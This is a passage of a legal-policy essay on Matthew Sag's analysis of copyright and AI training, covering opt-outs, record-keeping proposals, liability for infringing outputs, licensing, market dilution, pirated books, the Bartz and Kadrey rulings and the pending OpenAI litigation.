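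When Senator Mazie Hirono asked whether developers could get consent for billions of works, Harleston pointed out that streaming services already take in millions of licensed songs every week. He also said that some artists don't want to license their work at any price. The Beatles, for instance, stayed off streaming services for years.

The Copyright Alliance objected that an opt-out reverses the law, under which a user needs permission unless an exception applies. That objection depends on whether training is fair use, which is in dispute. If training is fair use, an exception applies, and an opt-out gives artists more than the law requires. The practical objections are stronger because they hold whether or not training is fair use. Opting out does not remove an artist's work from models already trained on it, and the Alliance warned that blocking web crawlers can also remove the artist's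 site from search results. Sag told the senators that the European Union's rules, which make commercial developers respect opt-outs but exempt researchers, had "something to recommend" them.

Rao gave the best evidence against Sag's view of licensed data. Adobe had trained its image generator, Firefly, on its own stock photography collection, and planned to add only openly licensed and out-of-copyright works. Rao said the smaller dataset had required more engineering to reach the quality Adobe wanted, but professionals were using the result. Sag had allowed for exceptions in specialized fields, and Adobe was well placed to be one because it already ran a stock photo business. Firefly doesn't show that anyone could build a general language model this way, and Rao agreed that more data makes a model more accurate and less biased.

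### A safe harbor and mandatory records

After the hearing, senators sent the witnesses further questions. In *Answers to Questions*, Sag proposed a safe harbor, a rule that protects anyone who meets certain conditions. Developers who took steps such as removing duplicates and preventing memorization could train on copyrighted works without having to prove fair use in court. The conditions would leave room for better methods as they appeared, and could also protect trademarks and people's likenesses.

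The safe harbor would be optional, partly to avoid conflict with the First Amendment, and developers who stayed outside it could still rely on fair use. This limits what it could achieve, because a company with good lawyers and confidence in its fair use defense would have little reason to accept the conditions. The proposal would probably appeal most to smaller developers who can't afford years of litigation.

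Record-keeping, by contrast, would be compulsory for anyone who relied on fair use to collect a large number of copyrighted works for training. Sag's plan had four parts:

1. Developers would record every work they copied, where they got it and which models they trained on it. This would include works they copied but never used.
2. For each new model that they released or that had commercial significance, they would publish a summary of the copyrighted works in the training data, with examples of what they had included and left out.
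3. A developer that kept the full list secret would have to give authors an easy way to check whether their works were in it.
4. The Copyright Office or another agency could audit the data to see whether the summary and the look-up tool were adequate.

Sag did not ask for the whole list to be published, because it might reveal trade secrets or personal information. He wanted lighter rules for universities and no disclosure for works used with permission. He thought the records would be little burden for developers, since they should be keeping them already. A title and web address don't always identify exactly what a developer copied, so Sag thought accurate records might require a permanent copy of the work, which authors may object to.

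These proposals meet part of what Ortiz and Harleston asked for. Both told the senators that artists can't protect their rights if they don't know what is in the data. Brooks said that anyone could already search the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, so a look-up tool is feasible. Ortiz and Harleston still disagree with Sag about consent, because the proposals would give an author who found her book in the records no right to have it removed. Congress does not appear to have enacted either the safe harbor or the record-keeping rules.

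### Who is liable for an infringing output

When someone types "Snoopy" into an image generator and receives an infringing drawing, a court has to decide who made the copy. Copyright infringement doesn't require bad intent or even knowledge. But courts generally hold a defendant directly liable only for volitional conduct, meaning that the defendant's own act caused the copy, not just its system responding automatically to someone else's request.

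Clarida (2025), in *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"*, traces the requirement to *Netcom*, a California trial court's decision from about thirty years ago. The court refused to hold an internet provider directly liable for copies its computers made automatically when a user posted something. Copyhype's *Pressing the reset button on volitional conduct* (2026) recounts how appeals courts later extended the idea. In *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), the Fourth Circuit protected a real estate website that had screened its users' photographs before they appeared. In *Cartoon Network* (2008), the Second Circuit protected a cable company whose system recorded television programs for its customers, because the customers pressed the button to record.

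In 2023 Sag did not predict whether courts would treat the user or the company as the one who makes an infringing copy with generative AI. A company that makes the copy is liable even if the infringement was an accident. If the user makes it, the company is liable only indirectly, for example because it encouraged the infringement or profited from infringement it could have stopped. Sag suggested that Congress might prefer a middle course that requires companies to take reasonable measures against infringement but doesn't make them liable for their users' independent choices.

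By the time of *Copyright's Jagged Frontier*, Sag had found something close to that middle course in the existing cases. He now reads volitional conduct as a question of proximate cause, or whether the defendant's conduct is connected closely enough to the harm to make them responsible. For Sag, this depends on whether the company could foresee the copying and took reasonable precautions. A company that knows its model draws Snoopy and does nothing about it would risk liability. He therefore thinks that developers who assume only their users are liable underestimate their own legal risk.

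This would be a sensible rule, but courts probably have not adopted it yet. Two of the cases Sag relies on, *CoStar* and *Fox v. Dish*, are on Copyhype's list of decisions based on who pressed the button. Copyhype also prefers proximate cause, but presents it as a reform. *Cartoon Network* is also binding in New York, where the OpenAI cases are pending. Sag's best response there would be that the cable customer chose an existing program for the machine to record, whereas the model produces the drawing when a user types only "Snoopy".

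Courts may soon have to reconsider the doctrine anyway. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the Supreme Court narrowed indirect liability, which gives copyright owners a reason to bring more direct claims.

### From filters to licenses

Sag concludes that developers have to filter prompts and outputs, and he expects the filters to lead to licensing. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that legal rules are a starting point for bargaining. Once a company can recognize Snoopy well enough to block images of him, it can also allow those images and pay the copyright owner.

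Sag models his proposal on Content ID, the system YouTube uses to find copyrighted material in uploaded videos. The owner of a matching work can block the video or take its advertising revenue. According to Sag, Content ID has paid owners more than $12 billion, and they choose the revenue in over 90% of claims. The comparison works fairly well for characters, whose owners are easy to identify. It works less well for a generated song that draws on thousands of recordings without copying any of them, because the filter has nothing to match and the company has no particular owner to pay.

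The deal that best fitted the prediction has since collapsed. On December 11, 2025, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license more than 200 characters for three years, for use in ChatGPT and the video generator Sora. In *The Mouse and the Model*, Sag (2025) called the deal "the template for the future" and wrote that the two companies had "effectively priced the risk of memorization". He also told Fortune (2025) that without such deals, AI companies have to filter prompts and outputs aggressively.

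Less than four months later, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora and winding down the partnership. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal had been entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee. The companies never finalized it and no money changed hands, according to The Express Tribune's *Disney's $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026). OpenAI said it was simplifying its range of products, so the collapse doesn't prove Sag wrong about licensing. But since nobody paid anything under the deal, it can't have set a price for memorization. In August, Disney agreed to let TikTok users make short videos that draw on its films and shows, according to CBS News' *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars* (2026). That suggests Disney is still willing to license its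 characters to the public, though TikTok is closer to YouTube than to Sora.

The evidence from music is better but mixed. Suno and Udio, which make song-generating models, have both settled with some of the major record labels that sued them. Suno reached an agreement with Warner and now trains on licensed music, according to *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026). Later the same month, Universal and Sony sued Suno over its new v6 models, which they say it indirectly trained on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Sony is the only major label without a Udio deal, and it sued Udio for a second time in July (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*).

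The labels also face a suit from the American Federation of Musicians over the alleged licensing of music to Suno and Udio, according to Paste's *Musicians union sues UMG and Warner Music over AI use* (2026). These disputes are largely about training data. They show that labels will sell licenses to companies they have sued, which partly supports Sag's point about bargaining, but they don't show that output filters created the market.

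### What filters block

Katrina Geddes objects in "Engineering Semiotic Democracy" (forthcoming 2026) that copyright filters on AI platforms suppress lawful expression, including many fair uses. A satirist may be entitled to mock Snoopy, but a filter that looks for Snoopy's name or ears will block the parody along with the copies. Sag accepts that filters will block too much and that this threatens one of the main benefits of generative AI, letting more people create things. He made a similar complaint about platforms like YouTube in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017), warning that under automated enforcement "private interests, not public policy" would decide how people take part in online culture.

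Licensing answers only part of this objection. It would help people who want to make ordinary Snoopy pictures if the character's owner agreed to a price, but owners have little reason to license parodies they dislike. The Content ID figures don't show how much lawful expression gets through. When an owner takes the advertising revenue from a video that was fair use, the claim counts toward the 90% even though the law gave the owner no right to the money. A YouTube user can also dispute a claim by pointing to the finished video, whereas an image generator that refuses a prompt leaves no picture to judge.

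## Market harm, licensing and pirated books

A developer could adopt every safeguard Sag proposes and still lose a fair use case. The safeguards keep a model from outputting copies of a book, but the fourth fair use factor concerns the effect on the book's market, which a use can harm even if no one sees a copy. For years Sag argued that this factor, too, should normally favor nonexpressive uses, but by 2023 he was listing exceptions.

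In his Senate testimony, Sag named three exceptions. A court might hold a commercial developer's lack of lawful access to its training data against it, he wrote, because copyright owners can't charge for transformative uses but can charge for access to their works. A court might also hold it against the developer if it ignored a website's terms of service or its robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages not to visit. He thought both points should count much less against nonprofit researchers. The third exception was for a developer that systematically extracts facts and other unprotected material from a website and then uses that material to replace the site. Sag found this argument plausible but told the senators, "I don't endorse the argument."

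In *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, Sag (2024) asks the same question about market harm, licensing and pirated books: does the use undermine the economic incentives that copyright exists to create, even if no one receives the original expression? This lets judges respond to conduct that seems unfair, but it also makes the principle less predictable, because almost any loss of income weakens somebody's incentive to write and courts have to decide which losses count.

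### Two rulings from California

Two judges of the same federal trial court in northern California ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. Both held that the training was fair use, but they disagreed sharply about market harm.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes Claude. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic took books from pirate sites and also bought print copies, tore off the bindings and scanned the pages. Anthropic wanted a permanent "central library" of all the books in the world, from which it chose training data. Alsup held that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that the pirated library copies were not.

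Alsup found that the copies used for training "did not and will not displace demand" for the authors' books, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. He refused to count as harm lost license fees or competition from new works that Claude might help people write. He wrote that the authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books.

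In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria called that comparison "inapt" because no schoolchild can produce countless books in almost no time. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta over the training of Llama. Meta had first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers generally didn't hold the training rights, which belonged to individual authors, and only one publisher proposed a price. After the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta trained on books from the shadow library Library Genesis instead.

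Chhabria found the training highly transformative. He considered three ways it might have hurt the authors. First, Llama might give readers the books for free, but neither side's expert could get it to reproduce more than 50 tokens of any book. Second, Meta might have deprived the authors of license fees for training, but he held that such fees don't count. Every fair use costs the owner the fee for that same use, so counting it would let the owner win every time. Third, Llama might help people flood the market with competing books. Chhabria thought this argument would often win, but the authors had barely made it and had no evidence for it, so he ruled for Meta.

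Chhabria also rejected part of Sag's analogy with the library cases. He pointed out that Google's search index would work just as well on books full of gibberish, whereas a language model needs good prose. It learns from the word choice, word order and syntax that authors use to express ideas. Brauneis's objection is similar. Chhabria raised the point under the second factor, where it carried little weight, but relied on it again when he considered competition.

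### Market dilution

The US Copyright Office had already endorsed the flooding argument, usually called market dilution. Its report on AI training came out in May 2025, one day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress and one day before it reportedly fired the head of the Office, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). The Office accepted that training a general-purpose model "will often be transformative", but it read the fourth fair use factor as covering any effect on a work's potential market, including sales lost to large numbers of AI-generated works of the same kind.

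In Chhabria's version, the harm depends on the kind of work. Readers who want Robert Caro's life of Lyndon Johnson will still buy it, but a lesser-known biography of Johnson could lose sales to AI-written ones. AI novels probably won't hurt Agatha Christie's sales, though they might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He thought news was especially vulnerable because readers of an article mostly want accurate information and care less about who wrote it.

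Chhabria credited Sag's 2024 article with the term "indirect" substitution but rejected its conclusion. Sag accurately reports both points in *Copyright and AI Training*, on his website. But the opinion blurs a distinction in the article. Sag had used "indirect expressive substitution" for a developer that mines a particular source, or a set of related works, and uses the material to replace them. He treated the general disadvantage to authors as a class separately and said that it "does not move the needle". Chhabria applied the term to that general disadvantage. He also attributed to Sag the view that outputs matter only if they infringe, although the article had left open the possibility that the narrower kind of harm could matter too.

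Sag makes two objections to dilution in his October 2026 brief. One is that copyright gives individual authors rights in particular works, while dilution describes a collective harm to everyone who writes in a genre. The statute's wording supports this, because the fourth factor refers to the market for "the copyrighted work". But Chhabria didn't dispute that an author has to show harm to her own book. He ruled against the thirteen authors partly because they never explained whether AI-generated books competed with theirs.

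Both sides can cite earlier cases here. The Supreme Court said in *Campbell* that the only harm that counts is market substitution. For Chhabria, buying a machine-written romance instead of a human one is substitution. Sag would answer that the machine's novel replaces the sale without replacing the author's expression, and that copyright encourages competition of that kind, as when Accolade sold its own games for Sega's console. Chhabria distinguished *Sega* because Accolade's games did not benefit from the creative expression in Sega's code. That difference is real, but it doesn't obviously justify liability, since human novelists also benefit from the expression in the books they read, and nobody thinks their competing novels are a legal harm. The remaining difference between human novelists and the machine is scale. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement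 Litigation*, quotes the Authors Alliance's warning about basing a rule on that: "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it."

Sag also objects that nobody will be able to prove dilution. Suppose a romance novelist shows that her sales fell by a fifth after chatbots became popular. She still has to show that readers bought machine-written romances instead of hers, and that the defendant's model produced enough of them to matter. She also has to show that she would have lost fewer sales to the same model if the developer had trained it without copyrighted books. Chhabria listed much the same gaps in the evidence against Meta, whose expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales.

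"Impossible" still seems too strong. Developers test how much different kinds of data improve their models, and the record in *Kadrey* contained evidence that books make a model better at producing long texts. Owners of stock photographs or gardening guides might be able to prove the rest, but Sag is probably right that most novelists will fail to.

### Replacing a particular source

Indirect expressive substitution, as Sag uses the term, is easier to trace than dilution. Suppose a newspaper spends six months finding out that a city overpaid for its water pipes. A chatbot then uses the story to answer questions about the findings in its own words. It has taken only facts, so it hasn't infringed, but people who would have visited the newspaper's site no longer need to. The newspaper can identify the story, the service that used it and perhaps even the lost visits. A novelist complaining of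 dilution usually can't show a similar connection between her book and the ones that outsell it.

In 2023 Sag described this as an argument that others might make, but declined to endorse it. In 2024 he wrote that such extraction "could very well strike" a court as unfair, but worried that the argument blurred copyright into unfair competition law. He quoted *Feist*, a case about copying a telephone directory, in which the Supreme Court said that copyright lets others build freely on the facts in a work. By October 2026 he had cautiously accepted that a court could weigh this harm under the fourth factor. He told the judge in a heading of his brief that it "may be a cognizable market harm in appropriate circumstances".

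Chatbots that search the web have made the concern more practical. In a 2025 essay on licensing, Sag describes how such a system retrieves and summarizes a dozen news stories, sometimes quoting or closely paraphrasing them. He thinks this makes a case for licenses. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) reports that publishers are losing readers and advertising revenue while AI systems answer questions from their content.

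Much of this harm, however, comes from what the service retrieves when a user asks a question, and a developer could train the same model without offering search. A court might therefore find a news search product unfair and still excuse the training. Sag also has not resolved his own objection from 2024. If anyone may repeat the facts about the water pipes, a judge needs a reason to penalize a company that repeats them efficiently. The damage to the newspaper's incentive to investigate is a reason, but it would apply equally to a rival paper that rewrites the story, and copyright has long allowed such rewriting.

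### Can anyone license the internet?

In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025), Sag argues that paying for training data, as authors say developers should, can't work for the largest models, because the data is valuable in bulk while any one item adds almost nothing. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Sag and his co-author Peter Yu calculated that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write that much.

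Suppose a developer sets aside $1 billion to pay for those 15 trillion tokens and divides it in proportion to length. The budget and the lengths of the first three items are hypothetical, but the last line follows from Sag's figure.

| Work | Tokens | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Social media post | 50 | about a third of a cent |
| News article | 1,500 | 10 cents |
| Novel | 150,000 | $10 |
| One year of the *New York Times* | about 47.5 million | about $3,200 |

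If a clerk paid $40 an hour takes half an hour to find an owner, agree terms and send the money, clearing each work costs $20. That is twice what the novel's author would receive and 200 times the article's value.

People often suggest a collecting society like ASCAP, which licenses public performances of music and divides the money among songwriters. Sag points out that ASCAP keeps its costs down by not paying anyone who has earned less than $100 by check or $1 by direct deposit. ASCAP also has data on which songs people play, whereas no one can reliably tell which texts shaped a chatbot's answer. An equivalent for AI would have to split its money among everyone who ever posted online, and Sag thinks it would work more like a tax.

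The Copyright Alliance says in its brief that "robust licensing markets" for AI training already exist. It cites, among others, OpenAI's deals with the Associated Press and Axel Springer, Amazon's deal with the *New York Times*, and Getty Images' deal with the search company Perplexity. Sag replies that in many such deals, AI companies are paying for something other than permission to train. Reddit doesn't own its users' posts and couldn't sue over them, so Google and OpenAI were mostly paying it for reliable access. Axel Springer and News Corp sold access to paywalled articles and the right to show summaries of them.

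This answers part of the Alliance's evidence. But Sag accepts that some deals do cover training, and the table suggests why his arithmetic doesn't settle the question for professional publishers. Developers have agreed to pay them hundreds of millions of dollars, so they don't value good writing by length. A publisher with thousands of books can also spread the cost of one negotiation over all of them, if it first gets the rights from its authors. Chhabria expected publishers to do this once developers had no free alternative, and he called the suggestion that adverse rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous". Sag has shown that nobody can clear the whole web, but this doesn't establish that a company can't license the books in a case like *Kadrey*.

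How much this matters legally depends on whether training is transformative. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an oil company's scientist had photocopied journal articles, which wasn't a transformative use. The Second Circuit counted lost license fees against the company because publishers already had a workable way to sell permission. The same court held in *HathiTrust* that lost fees don't count when the use is transformative, and both California judges refused to count them for training. If the New York court agrees, Sag doesn't need to prove that licensing is impossible. If it finds training less transformative, the Alliance's list of deals becomes much stronger evidence.

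### Pirated copies

Alsup did not accept the training as an excuse for the pirated library. Anthropic had kept books even after deciding never to train on them, so he treated building the library as a separate use with its own fair use analysis. He wrote that a person who copies a textbook from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop" (quoted in Authors Alliance's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training its LLMs*, 2025). He also doubted that piracy could be fair use even if a developer trained on the copies immediately and then deleted them, but he didn't base the decision on that.

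He then certified a class covering nearly 7 million works, as Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) reports. Statutory damages normally start at $750 per work, so Anthropic risked losing billions of dollars at trial. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The amount reflects what Anthropic might have lost at trial and is weak evidence of what a license to train would be worth. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

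Chhabria took the opposite approach, holding that the downloading had to be judged by its ultimate purpose, which was training. Piracy could still matter if it helped the shadow libraries, for instance by bringing them advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence that it did. Meta had used BitTorrent, which collects pieces of a file from many other users and by default uploads pieces to them in return. Chhabria postponed deciding the claim that Meta had distributed books this way.

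Sag agrees with Chhabria that a court should judge the downloading together with the training, at least where both belong to a single process. But Anthropic kept books it had no plans to train on, so Alsup's result may be right on those facts even under Sag's approach.

Sag would judge the use of pirated books by whether the developer bypassed a real market for lawful access. He wrote in 2024 that it would be "a bit churlish" to blame OpenAI for using pirated copies if nobody would sell it digital books without a promise not to analyze them. His 2026 brief notes that publishers generally weren't offering digital collections for training at the relevant time. The alternative was to buy and scan millions of printed books, and he thinks the court has to decide on the evidence whether that was reasonable. Anthropic's scanning suggests that a well-funded company could do it.

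Sag's position is tougher on developers than *Kadrey* was. Chhabria said in a footnote that the loss of isolated sales to AI companies could not outweigh such a transformative use, while Sag thinks that bypassing the market for copies could count against fair use. The Copyright Alliance would go further and weigh knowing use of pirated material heavily against fair use. Sag's test fits the fourth factor better because it depends on what the piracy cost authors, whereas the Alliance relies partly on the idea that a wrongdoer doesn't deserve the defense. Sag argued in his 2024 article that fair use has no such requirement.

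### The OpenAI litigation

All of these disputes are now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. According to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), a dozen similar cases were joined there in April 2025, and in September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works.

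On September 1, the Justice Department filed a statement urging Stein to hold that training language models is fair use. It rejected the market dilution theory and warned that a broad licensing requirement would threaten American innovation, competition and national security. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag "broadly" agreed, accepting that training is highly transformative and that copyright does not protect authors from competition as such. But he thought the Department should have explained why licensing is feasible for millions of songs but not for billions of works. He called the filing a huge victory for OpenAI, though Stein is free to ignore it.

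Sag's own brief of October 29 is less favorable to OpenAI. He thinks training is transformative and rejects the market dilution argument, but the brief supports neither party because he thinks two issues depend on the evidence: whether OpenAI's products replace particular sources, and whether the company bypassed a lawful market when it took books from shadow libraries. Either issue could go against the defendants. The first matters most to the newspapers, whose claims no court has yet decided in a ruling on AI training, and the second matters most to the book authors.

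Stein approved the filing of 56 such briefs on November 6 and does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. If he accepts Sag's framework, he may not be able to rule entirely for OpenAI without a trial. Judges decide whether a use is fair, but a jury has to resolve any genuine dispute about the underlying facts, which could include whether OpenAI had a reasonable way to buy the books.
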